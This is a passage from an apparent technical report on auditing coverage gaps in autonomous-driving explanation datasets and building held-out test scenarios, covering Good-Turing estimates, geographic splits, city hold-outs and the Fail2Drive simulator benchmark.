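The simplest count is the number of clips for each value. If no clip is tagged "fully blocked", the dataset has a gap. Combinations also matter, because a dataset can contain blocked roads and unlit nights but no blocked road on an unlit night.

Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of all ten. Even if every BDD-X training clip showed a different one, the dataset would cover only 1.6% of them. Pairs of values are far more manageable because there are only 720, from 45 ways to choose two attributes and 16 combinations of values for each choice. There are 7,680 triples, from 120 ways to choose three attributes and 64 combinations for each.

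*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage for combinations of any size t as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. Heavy rain on a dry surface is not valid, so the real number of pairs for the taxi is a little below 720.

The paper also defines a measure for comparing two datasets, the share of combinations in one that never appear in the other. If recordings from the taxi's future city contain 600 different pairs and 90 of them are missing from the training data, the measure is 90/600, or 15%. This is often the more useful number because it leaves out combinations that are valid in theory but never appear in the city's recordings.

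Full pairwise coverage can still leave an important gap. The four clips below contain every possible pair of values for three attributes.

| Clip | Weather | Light | Road ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | open |
| 2 | dry | night | blocked |
| 3 | rain | day | blocked |
| 4 | rain | night | open |

Pairwise coverage is 12 out of 12, but no clip shows a blocked road on a rainy night. A model could learn to predict blocked roads from the weather and time of day alone, labeling roads as blocked on dry nights and rainy days. It would then treat every road as open on a rainy night. Counting triples would reveal the missing combinations, since the clips contain only four of the eight possible triples.

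How many inputs to combine is a matter of judgement. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. Those studies concern conventional software, where a fault may be in a particular branch of the code. A trained model has no such branches, so the figure is at best a rough guide. Pairs and triples are a sensible minimum, with larger combinations added where a particular danger requires them.

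Measured coverage also depends on how finely the categories divide driving scenarios. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports coverage for 113,767 segments of driving. In its coarse classification, the first 12,233 segments included every scenario class. When another layer of features was added, all 113,767 segments covered only 48% of the classes, and 15 of the 175 classes that appeared accounted for three quarters of the segments. With every feature included, 3,702 classes had no segments. That was too many to examine one by one, so the researchers looked for missing pairs of features instead.

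Coverage formulas count a combination as present after a single clip, but even a handful of clips is too few for training because they add very little to the loss. An audit should therefore report how many clips each combination has.

### Estimating what is absent

If a situation occurs in a share p of clips, the chance that n independent clips contain no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a situation occurs once in 100,000 clips and the dataset has 16,803 clips, np is 0.168 and the chance that the dataset has no example of it is about 85%. Missing one such situation hardly matters, but the long tail contains many. A thousand different situations this rare would together make up 1% of traffic, and about 845 would be missing from the data.

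The calculation can also be reversed to find how common a situation must be for a dataset of a given size to be likely to contain it. With 16,803 independent clips, we can be 95% confident of having at least one example of a given type if it occurs more than about once in 5,600 clips. To be equally confident of having at least one example of each of 1,000 types, each type must occur more than about once in 1,700 clips. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning, known as the coupon collector's problem, to judge whether a set of motorway scenarios is complete.

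#### The Good-Turing estimate

These formulas require the frequency of each situation, which nobody knows for situations that have never been recorded. The Good-Turing estimate avoids the problem by using types that appear exactly once:

estimated unseen share = f₁ / n

The fraction f₁/n estimates the share of future clips that belong to types the dataset lacks, where f₁ is the number of types with exactly one clip and n is the number of clips. If a dataset has 10,000 independent clips and 300 types appear only once, the estimate is 300/10,000, so about 3% of future clips should belong to missing types.

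This works because a clip removed at random can stand in for the next clip from the road. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 clips only if it was the sole example of that type, and the chance of picking such a clip is 300 in 10,000.

The estimate is reasonably accurate for a dataset of 10,000 clips. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error for n clips is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true frequencies are, so the typical error here is at most 0.8 percentage points.

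Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on clip types missing from the training data when they make up only 3% of clips. If a model explains 90% of clips correctly when their type is in the data and 40% when it is not, its overall accuracy is 0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 40% = 88.5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same decomposition and extends the idea from types with no examples to types with fewer than a chosen minimum, such as five.

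Pal and colleagues tested the measure on movement data from wearable sensors and on hospital records, but not on driving. In one set of wearable data, dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 types, and a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. They calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give an unseen type a probability of zero, so the 95% includes only rare types that appeared in the data. Their results show how easily the choice of categories can change the answer, so auditors should fix the categories before they calculate anything.

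#### Clips from the same drive

Good-Turing assumes that clips are independent, but clips from the same drive are not. A car that encounters a flooded street may record five clips of it in a row, so the flood no longer counts as a type seen once, even though the dataset contains only one flood. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when neighbouring observations strongly resemble each other, the estimate can remain too low no matter how much data there is.

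The solution is to leave out whole drives instead of single clips. The estimate is then the number of clips whose type appears in only one drive, divided by the total number of clips. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 drives of ten clips each. In 60 of those drives, five clips share a type found in no other drive, and every other type appears in at least two drives. No type has exactly one clip, so the ordinary Good-Turing estimate is 0. Leaving out whole drives gives 60 × 5 / 10,000, or 3%.

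The earlier 85% chance of absence is also too low, because clips from the same video are not independent. BDD-X clips come from at most 6,984 videos. If a rare situation fills the whole video whenever it occurs, the dataset had at most 6,984 independent chances to include it, and the chance of absence rises to at least 93%.

Even the corrected estimate applies only to further drives of the same kind. Boston recordings can yield a very low unseen share and still lack much of what happens in Singapore. For a new city, comparing the training data with local recordings is the better measure.

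### Auditing the explanations

Suppose 50 training clips show a fully blocked road, and the blockage is why the driver stopped in 30 of them. The annotator mentioned the blockage in only four of those 30 and wrote that traffic ahead had stopped in the other 26. An audit of the video would count 50 examples of a blocked road, but only four teach the model to give the blockage as the reason for stopping. The other 26 teach it to give stopped traffic as the reason, which may be true but leaves out the blockage.

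Auditors need three counts for each scenario class: clips that show the scenario, clips where it explains the vehicle's action, and clips whose justification names it. The second count requires human judgement, because a cyclist can be in view without being the reason the vehicle acted as it did. It also helps to look for justifications that name a cause the video does not show.

Published criticism of BDD-X suggests that such an audit would find problems. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) object that a large portion of the dataset's clips are uneventful, such as a car cruising along a highway at constant speed. In other clips the driver breaks traffic rules, for example by not stopping at a stop sign, so the annotator has to justify an action that has no good justification. Shen and colleagues give no percentages for either problem, and they were introducing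 their own dataset. The rule-breaking clips are worth finding even if there are few, because SFT treats their explanations as correct answers.

*X-Blocks* gives firmer evidence of what the explanations contain, using language models to sort 16,392 BDD-X explanations into its 32 contexts. Following other vehicles, obeying traffic lights and keeping to a suitable speed make up a substantial portion, while roundabouts, closures and altered traffic patterns are among the rarest. The counts span several orders of magnitude. Some of this imbalance reflects ordinary driving, but a model trained on this data has very few examples to learn from when it must explain a closed road.

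The sorting's headline accuracy of 91% covers only explanations on which two human annotators had agreed. Accuracy was 60% against labels that the annotators settled in a meeting, apparently for the explanations they had disagreed about. The published scores imply an overall accuracy of roughly 87% to 91%. Errors were more common in rare contexts, where correct counts matter most for an audit.

The study also assigned each explanation only one context. "The car slows because it is raining and the light is red" has to count as either weather or traffic signals, so the totals omit the other cause. The study also merged descriptions with justifications, so a sentence about a car waiting at a red light because an ambulance is passing could be counted under traffic signals. An audit should allow several causes per explanation and classify only the justification.

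The audit should also use the text that the model trains on. Before training DriveBLIP2, Ling and colleagues took DRAMA, a dataset of 17,785 clips, and cut its explanations down to a template of object, action and position. This makes the output concise, but a reason such as poor visibility doesn't fit the template easily. An audit of the original DRAMA text might therefore find causes that were missing from the text used to train DriveBLIP2.

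Trajectory data has a similar imbalance. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes. They also introduce KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of rare scenarios. Even common manoeuvres can be hard to explain. A car may drive straight on because a police officer has waved it through, and a regular turn may be the start of a detour. Manoeuvre counts are therefore useful for judging what a planner can learn to do, but provide little information about the reasons.

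### Diversity and volume

Once an audit has found gaps, developers have to decide what data to collect. A common claim is that diversity matters more than volume. Jaiswal (2026) tested this in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, using a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop. The model received the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users, but no images or text. It was scored on surprise, which is its error in predicting its own internal representation of the next part of the scene, so a lower score is better.

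The training data came from nuPlan, with drives from several American cities and Singapore, and from Argoverse 2, with drives from Miami and Austin. Jaiswal tested every model on 24,988 other Argoverse 2 scenarios. The shares in the third column can be calculated from the sizes of the two datasets.

| Training data | Scenarios | Share from Argoverse 2 | Surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
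| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0% | 0.273 ± 0.008 | 3 |
| Mixed | 63,000 | about 76% | 0.228 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 100% | 0.264 | 1 |
| Mixed, full size | 263,000 | about 76% | 0.236 ± 0.009 | 3 |

At equal size, the mixed data reduced surprise by 16.5% compared with nuPlan alone. But about three quarters of the mixed data came from the cities used in the test, while none of the nuPlan data did. The comparison therefore shows that training on data from the place of use helps, but not that diversity helps in a city absent from the data. nuPlan also spans two continents, so "single geography" is a poor description of it.

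The comparison with 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios is more relevant, since both models had trained on the test cities and the one with less data did better. But it is also the weakest result, because Jaiswal ran that condition only once, the training became unstable, and he did not adjust its settings. Quadrupling the mixed data did not improve performance, which is evidence against data volume as the explanation, at least for this model.

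The scores may not be comparable, because each model's error is measured in a representation it learned itself, and the formula doesn't fix the scale of that representation. A model with smaller internal values could get a lower error score without predicting traffic any better. Jaiswal acknowledges that planning and camera input remain untested, and the study has no bearing on explanations.

The absence formula helps show when more varied data should improve coverage more than additional data from the same source. Suppose roundabouts appear once in 100,000 clips in one country and once in 1,000 in another. Doubling a dataset of 16,803 clips from the first country with more clips from that country lowers the chance of having no roundabout from 85% to 71%. Replacing half of the original clips with clips from the second country lowers it to about 0.02% without enlarging the dataset.

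If fallen trees, by contrast, are about equally rare in both countries, mixing the data hardly changes the chance of finding one, so developers need either far more clips or a targeted search. Diversifying the data therefore helps more than adding clips when a situation is common somewhere else, but volume still matters for situations that are rare everywhere.

### How an audit can mislead

Wrong tags distort the counts of the rarest classes most. Suppose 5 of 16,803 clips show a fully blocked road, and a tagger finds 73% of such clips but also applies the tag to 1% of the others. It will label about 172 clips as blocked roads, and 168 of those labels will be wrong. The audit would report that blocked roads are well covered when the data contains only five examples. People can check 172 clips in an afternoon and remove the false examples, but they won't find the one or two blocked roads that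 the tagger missed.

Tagging errors affect combinations of attributes even more than single attributes. If a tagger is right 90% of the time on each of ten attributes, and its errors are independent, only 35% of clips will have all ten tags correct. Many of the combinations that appear exactly once will then be the result of tagging errors, so the Good-Turing estimate will be too high.

Careful tagging can't make up for an attribute that is missing from the list. The taxi's table has no entry for a police officer directing traffic, so the audit would count a clip of an officer waving cars through a red light as an ordinary traffic-light clip. How serious this is depends partly on how the ODD is written. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything they do not exclude, from restrictive ones, which include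 only what they list. Under a permissive definition, the taxi has to handle the officer even though the audit never counted one. Under a restrictive definition, the officer is outside the ODD, but the taxi must still detect that it has left the ODD.

One way to find missing entries is to look for driving that the list does not describe. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) measures how much of the ODD the collected scenarios cover and, separately, whether they capture everything relevant in the recordings. Its example uses more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and coverage reaches 100% under certain conditions. An explanation audit can do something similar by having people describe a random sample of clips in their own words and checking which of their reasons don't match any entry in the table.

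Near-duplicate clips inflate the counts, and sorting clips by drive only partly corrects this. If cars from the same fleet pass one set of roadworks every day for a month, the dataset gains 30 drives and perhaps a hundred clips that all show the same barriers, signs and lane. Counting by drive would treat these as 30 independent examples of roadworks instead of one. Auditors can catch this by grouping clips by location and date and counting each site once.

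## Building a test from unseen scenarios

A coverage audit can show that the training data has five clips of blocked roads, or none, but not what the model does on a blocked road. To find that out, testers need scenarios the model has not trained on, which the usual way of setting test data aside rarely provides.

### Why a random split hides the failure

In a random split, a team shuffles its clips and sets aside, say, a tenth of them for testing. The test clips contain the same situations as the training clips in about the same proportions. If 5 in 16,803 clips show a blocked road, a test set of 2,000 will probably have one such clip or none, and a model that fails on every blocked road can still score above 99.9%. A random split also doesn't expose a model that relies on a shortcut such as the dashboard indicator, because the indicator predicts braking in the held-out recordings too.

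Shuffling also puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Suppose each video yields four clips and the team assigns each clip separately, with a 10% chance of it going to the test set. For a test clip to have no clip from the same video in the training set, the other three must also have gone to the test set, which has a one in a thousand chance (0.1³). Keeping each video's clips together solves this, but cars from one fleet drive the same streets repeatedly, so those streets can still appear in both sets.

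In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how much planners' scores rise when they are tested on streets from their training data. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a planner real sensor recordings from four cities and scores its proposed path out of 100. A path that leaves the road scores zero. In NAVSIM's standard split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

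They made a new geographic split, which assigns whole districts to training, validation or testing, and trained one version of each planner on it and another on the standard split. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The standard-split version had often trained on other drives through the same places, but the geographic-split version had not.

| Planner | Input | Standard split | Geographic split | Fall in points |
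|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | the car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP has no sensors and cannot recognise a place, so its fall of 1.5 points suggests how much of the decline comes from other differences between the training sets. The rest appears to come from memorised locations. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points where a standard-split training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The standard-split versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also mapped road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road.

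The comparison is valid only because both versions were tested on the same scenes. When each version was tested on its own split's test set, Latent TransFuser's score fell by only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP's rose by 2.3, because the new test set has a different mix of cities and scenes. A team that simply replaces its random test set with one that looks harder may therefore measure the difference between the test sets instead of how much the model memorized.

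Poh and colleagues scored only paths and maps, but an explanation model could memorise places in the same way. After training on many drives past one corner, it might output "because there is a stop sign" even when a lorry hides the sign and the car has stopped for a pedestrian. Test clips for explanations should therefore come from videos and streets that are both absent from the training data.

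### What to hold out, alter or build

If the test uses different streets from the training data, the model can't rely on having memorized them, but those streets may still contain only ordinary traffic. To test unfamiliar situations, testers can withhold some situations from training, change recorded ones or create new ones.

| Design | Example | What it isolates | What can confound it |
|---|---|---|---|
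| Hold out a city | train in Boston, test in Singapore | performance in one new place | road layout, traffic rules, weather and amount of data all change together |
| Hold out a scenario class | remove all blocked roads from training | response to a situation absent from fine-tuning | overlooked examples, and objects that usually accompany the class |
| Hold out a combination | train on blocked roads and on rainy nights, but never both at once | ability to combine familiar elements | few test clips, perhaps all from one place |
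| Alter a familiar scene | darken a recording or replace an obstacle | effect of a single change | editing artefacts, and a recorded response that no longer fits |
| Build a scene in simulation | put a wall across a street | response to events too rare or dangerous to record | artificial images and road users |

The most direct way to test whether an explanation model can deal with an unfamiliar scenario, such as a road blocked by a fallen tree, is to hold out all clips of blocked roads from training. But if 50 training clips show blocked roads and a tagger finds 73% of them, 13 or 14 stay in the training set and the class is no longer unseen. People therefore need to look for the clips the tagger missed, including by searching the text of the justifications. Comparing the model with a second one, trained with the blocked roads left in and an equal number of other clips taken out, shows how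 much of the failure comes from the missing class. If both models do badly on the test clips, those clips may just be hard.

A combination test helps narrow down the cause of a wrong explanation. Suppose a model correctly explains stops at blocked roads in daylight and ordinary stops on rainy nights, but explains a stop at a blocked road on a rainy night with "the light is red." Its training included both the obstacle and the weather, so the error can't be due to an unfamiliar object. The model may be relying on a pattern that links weather to causes, or it may fail to detect the obstacle in the dark. Clips of other obstacles on rainy nights would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

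Altering a recording changes the images but keeps the street and traffic the same. *RoCA* describes tests of SparseDrive on nuScenes images with artificial motion blur and low light. Blur raised SparseDrive's average error from 0.65 to 0.73 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.37%. The low-light error was 0.58 metres, lower than on clean images, which suggests that the darkening was mild or that the low-light and clean tests differed in some other way. A darkened daytime image also lacks the headlights, reflections and glare of a real night.

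A street-image generator could make larger changes. *CityGen* (2026) describes one that follows a detailed map of the road and copies a city's look from example pictures. Its purpose is to help models adapt to new cities, but a tester could use the same method to make a Boston street look like one in Singapore while keeping its layout. If a model failed on that image but could still handle generated pictures in the style of Boston, the unfamiliar appearance would be the likely cause.

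Edits are riskier when the model has to explain what the car did, because the edited scene has to fit the recorded action. If a tester adds a fallen tree to a clip in which the car drives on, the car appears to drive through the tree, and no explanation is right. In a clip where the car stops at a red light, the tester can turn the light green and add the tree just beyond the stop line. The car should still stop, but the correct justification is now the tree.

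### Holding out a city

City hold-outs are common because datasets already record where each drive took place. They test whether a system trained in one city will work in another, but they make it hard to tell why it fails.

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on nuScenes data from either Boston or Singapore and tested them in both cities. Their reference planner used an image encoder pretrained on labelled photographs. After training in Boston, it had an average error over three seconds of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, 9.77 times as much. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%, a factor of 19.34 (19.43 in the abstract). After training in Singapore, it had an average error of 0.87 metres there and 1.11 metres in Boston, only 1.28 times as much.

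Naeinian and colleagues point to Singapore's left-hand traffic, but a planner has to switch sides of the road in both directions, so this doesn't by itself explain why the error grows more in one direction than the other. The asymmetry also depends on the encoder. When the researchers fine-tuned a large encoder pretrained with a method called I-JEPA, the error grew 6.1 times from Boston to Singapore and 7.7 times from Singapore to Boston. When they kept the same encoder frozen, the factors were 9.8 and 1.1, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of these differences. The abstract of a later version of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* omits the ratios and refers only to severe degradation.

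*RoCA* reports much smaller errors for the same two cities. It tests two planners trained without any data from the new city, then fine-tunes them on recordings from that city and tests them again.

| Planner | Test city | Error before | Collisions before | Error after | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T | Singapore | 1.245 m | 0.430% | 1.193 m | 0.263% |
| | Boston | 1.157 m | 0.224% | 1.105 m | 0.190% |
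| SparseDrive-S | Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| | Boston | 1.014 m | 0.241% | 0.671 m | 0.122% |

SparseDrive's cross-city error in Singapore is 0.904 metres. Training on Singapore recordings reduced its error there by 40%, to 0.544 metres, but reduced VAD-T's by only 4%. This comparison shows how much data from the new city helped each planner. It can't give a generalisation gap because it doesn't include either planner's score in its original training city.

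The ratio of errors can also be low when a model performs poorly in both cities, just as the gap was small despite poor performance in one of Cui and colleagues' tests. One of Naeinian and colleagues' planners, which used an encoder called DINOv2, had an error of 3.69 metres in Singapore, where it was trained, and 3.80 metres in Boston, a ratio of only 1.03. Testers should report both scores alongside any ratio.

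The amount of data also differs between cities. Boston supplies 55.8% of the nuScenes training set, according to *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, so a planner trained only there has 44% less data as well as no examples from Singapore. The imbalance is larger in NAVSIM, which has 73 hours of training data from Las Vegas and 6 from Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues' reference planner averaged 48.9 points in the other three cities after training in Singapore and 56.8 after training in Boston. They give left-hand traffic and the small amount of data as possible reasons for the lower score, but the test can't separate their effects.

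Holding out a city with the same traffic rules removes one of these confounds. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the standard NAVSIM training set but kept Boston and Las Vegas, where people also drive on the right. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the loss was unrelated to recognising places.

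Poh and colleagues report that another team, Löwens and colleagues, also removed Pittsburgh from the training data but found no drop in DrivoR's performance on a harder NAVSIM test, which includes scenes redrawn from positions off the recorded path. The two teams used different planners and different scenes. Memory of a street may help most when the camera view closely matches a recorded one, but neither experiment settles this.

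None of these studies scored explanations.

### Fail2Drive

A simulator lets testers change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The two routes in a pair share a road, starting positions and traffic. One uses a standard CARLA scenario or an open road, and the other introduces something new. The routes average 219 metres, which is short enough that testers can trace most failures to a single scenario.

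The new scenarios belong to 17 classes in four categories. The last column gives the average change in a combined score from familiar to unseen routes for the four models that drove well on the familiar ones.

| Category | Unseen scenarios | Correct response | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | roadworks to the right of the road; roadworks in the opposite lane; a picture of a child or a red light on an advert or bus stop; objects that leave room to pass; a crowd on the pavement | drive on normally | −4% |
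| Visual, steering | a car parked at an odd angle; roadworks with parts missing or replaced; an unfamiliar obstacle | steer around it | −34% |
| Visual, braking | a partly covered stop sign; a car ahead braking without brake lights; an ordinary car taking the right of way; an animal crossing; a pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object | slow down or stop | −7% |
| Behaviour | a pedestrian crossing beside roadworks; pedestrians walking along the lane; a fully blocked road; a wall across the road | do something the usual training scenarios rarely require | −54% |

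The combined score is the harmonic mean of two others. The success rate S is the share of routes that a model completes without an infraction, and the driving score D gives partial credit for progress, minus penalties. The harmonic mean is

H = 2DS / (D + S)

so a model can't do well on H by doing well on only one of them. Each model drove the routes with three random seeds, and Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged the results.

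| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, unseen | Change in success | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| ORION | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
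| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | full simulator data, hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. Relative changes can look large when a model starts from a low score. For example, UniAD's combined score on the steering scenarios rose by 84%, but only to 13.0.

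#### What the pairs isolate

The visual categories allow the clearest comparison because the driving task hardly changes. A model that brakes for a pedestrian should also brake for a crocodile. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ both reacted more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which suggests that they recognise animals partly by their resemblance to people.

The steering scenarios were harder. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from the roadworks but left the lane blocked, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1. TransFuser++ often predicted that badly parked cars stood at CARLA's usual angle rather than their actual one, yet it sometimes steered past them safely. In those cases, an explanation based on the prediction would have misdescribed the parked car even though the manoeuvre was correct.

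For most of the behavioural scenarios, the familiar route has no obstacle, so a model goes from following an open road to waiting 60 seconds for a wall to disappear. The fall of 53.6% therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and a harder task. A familiar scenario with a long wait would separate the two effects, but as Gerstenecker and colleagues note, the standard training scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can pass.

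The wall was the hardest of these scenarios. In four of the five cases it was covered with a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it was brick. All four stronger models fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0. At one picture wall, SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph. At another wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed. TransFuser++ also failed, even though it uses lidar, which measures distance and so can detect that a photograph is flat.

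A model can pass the blocked-road scenario by waiting for a minute, so a pass would not prove that it understood the scene. A model that mistakes the blockage for a traffic queue would also wait and pass.

#### SimLingo's false reasons

SimLingo is the most relevant of the seven models here because it is a vision-language model that can describe its driving in words. Its worst language failure came when pedestrians walked along its lane, where the correct response is to follow slowly or overtake with care. Its text often referred to following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases.

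Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language used in training. In their example, SimLingo gave a common reason for driving slowly that it had learned in training, but the real reason was different. It did predict a lower speed, so its action was partly right even though its explanation was false. The example shows that this failure can occur, but they don't report how often SimLingo's text was wrong across the benchmark.

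SimLingo's success rate also fell further than that of any other camera-based driving model. Pretraining on web images and text did not prevent this drop, but one model is too little evidence to tell whether such pretraining helps in general.

Its other failures need more careful interpretation. Stickers and snow on stop signs raised its rate of stop infractions from 6% to 33%. It usually did stop, but too far from the line, and CARLA penalised it for that. A tester would have been wrong to conclude from the infraction that it had missed the sign and that its explanation was false.

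#### What the planners with simulator data add

PlanT 2.0 gets the position of every object directly from the simulator instead of from cameras, so it can't mistake a photograph for a road or overlook an obstacle in the dark. Its combined score still fell from 86.4 to 64.8. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from the roadworks and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, because the mailbox stood on the centre line where CARLA usually puts a cone.

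So bad perception can't be the whole cause. PlanT 2.0 had learned to react to particular arrangements of objects instead of to the space they take up. Other models may have both problems, and better cameras would fix only the perception problem. An explanation model could likewise correctly list a tree, a queue and a traffic light, then wrongly give the light as the reason for stopping because it usually is.

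The rule-based expert, PDMLite-F2D, fell by only 1.7%. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios, and it also receives data from the simulator, so its result is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning. It does show that almost all the routes are solvable. Without that check, the zeros at the wall could have meant that the scenario was impossible.

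Testers can also use the expert to test a separate describer, which can't drive the routes itself. They can record the expert's drives and ask the describer to explain them. The expert drives correctly, so bad driving can't confuse the description. Testers also know which object they added and can remove it to check whether it was the reason the expert stopped, which they can't do with dashcam video.

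For each pair of scenarios, testers should write down in advance how the explanation ought to change. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the action should stay the same, but the justification should name the animal. When roadworks appear beside the road, neither the action nor the justification should change.

### How many scenarios a test needs

Fail2Drive has about six pairs per class. To see how much a test of that size can show, suppose a model fails in a share p of scenarios. As in the calculation for situations missing from a dataset, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

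(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than p. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that passed all six routes in a class could still fail on more than a third of such scenarios. Even if a model answered all 58 of Yuan and colleagues' London questions correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials if the model never fails and 473 if it fails once.

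The bound also covers only one group of scenarios. Showing a failure rate below 1% separately for each of 17 classes takes 17 × 299 = 5,083 trials without a failure. If the tester wants 95% confidence that all 17 bounds hold at once, each class needs 580 such trials, or 9,860 in total. It makes sense to run most trials on the classes where a failure would do the most harm.

The trials must also be independent. Six routes with three seeds each make 18 runs, and treating those runs as independent would lower the bound from 39% to 15%. But a model that stops for a hay bale under one seed will probably stop for it under the next, so the true bound stays close to 39%. Extra trials should vary the place, the obstacle, the light and the other traffic. Even then, the bound applies only to the range of scenarios the tester drew from, and any claim about safety on the road also requires mileage.

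Finding a gap takes fewer trials than proving that failures are rare, and pairing each familiar route with an unseen counterpart reduces the number further. For example, a model might succeed on 79 of 100 familiar routes and 55 of their unseen counterparts. If it fails only the unseen route in 26 pairs, fails only the familiar route in 2, and has matching results in the other 72, the 24-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With the same totals from 200 unrelated routes, the margin would be about 13 points, because some of the difference could come from easier or harder roads. A hundred pairs are therefore enough to detect a large overall fall, but not to measure it well within each class.

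### Leakage and tuning to the test

A scenario missing from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in the pretraining data. Much of this overlap is welcome, since an explanation model is supposed to learn what fallen trees are in general during pretraining. Fail2Drive's rules allow pretraining on large collections of images, text and real driving, but prohibit training on the benchmark's own routes, scenario definitions and objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace whether a model was trained on similar objects elsewhere.

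The problem is greater when pretraining includes the test material. In the Boston-to-Singapore test, Naeinian and colleagues got their best result from an encoder pretrained on unlabelled nuScenes images. The error rose only from 0.79 to 0.95 metres, and the collision rate fell. But nuScenes contains both cities, so unless the researchers left out the Singapore images, the encoder had already learned from the streets that were supposed to be new. That would be a realistic test only for a company that can film a city before launching there.

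Because the answers are text, a VLM trained on web data may already have read the justifications in BDD-X, which has been public since 2018. The safest test clips are private recordings made after the model's training data was collected. Testers can also check for this by replacing the video with grey frames, as in the earlier test for shortcuts. If the model still gives the annotator's unusual reason, it has either memorised the answer or found a clue in the question.

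Even a test built from unseen scenarios becomes less reliable when a team reuses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the team tests 20 versions on 100 unseen routes, every version has a true success rate of 60%, and their results vary independently. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, so reporting that score overstates the version's ability by about 9 points. If the team also studies each failure and adds training data to fix it, the scenarios are no longer unseen.

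To prevent this, developers can use one set of scenarios as often as they like while someone outside the team keeps a second set private for a final test. Fail2Drive's tools make this practical in simulation, since users can change obstacles and positions without rewriting the scenario code, and the expert can confirm that each new route is solvable. The private set should include whole classes of scenarios that the developers have never tested, as well as new versions of familiar ones.

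### From simulation to the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues describe CARLA as only pseudo-realistic and do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. They argue that robustness in simulation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. It may not always be necessary, because a model trained on real video could fail in CARLA just because the images look artificial. Pairing routes removes part of this problem, since both routes look equally artificial.

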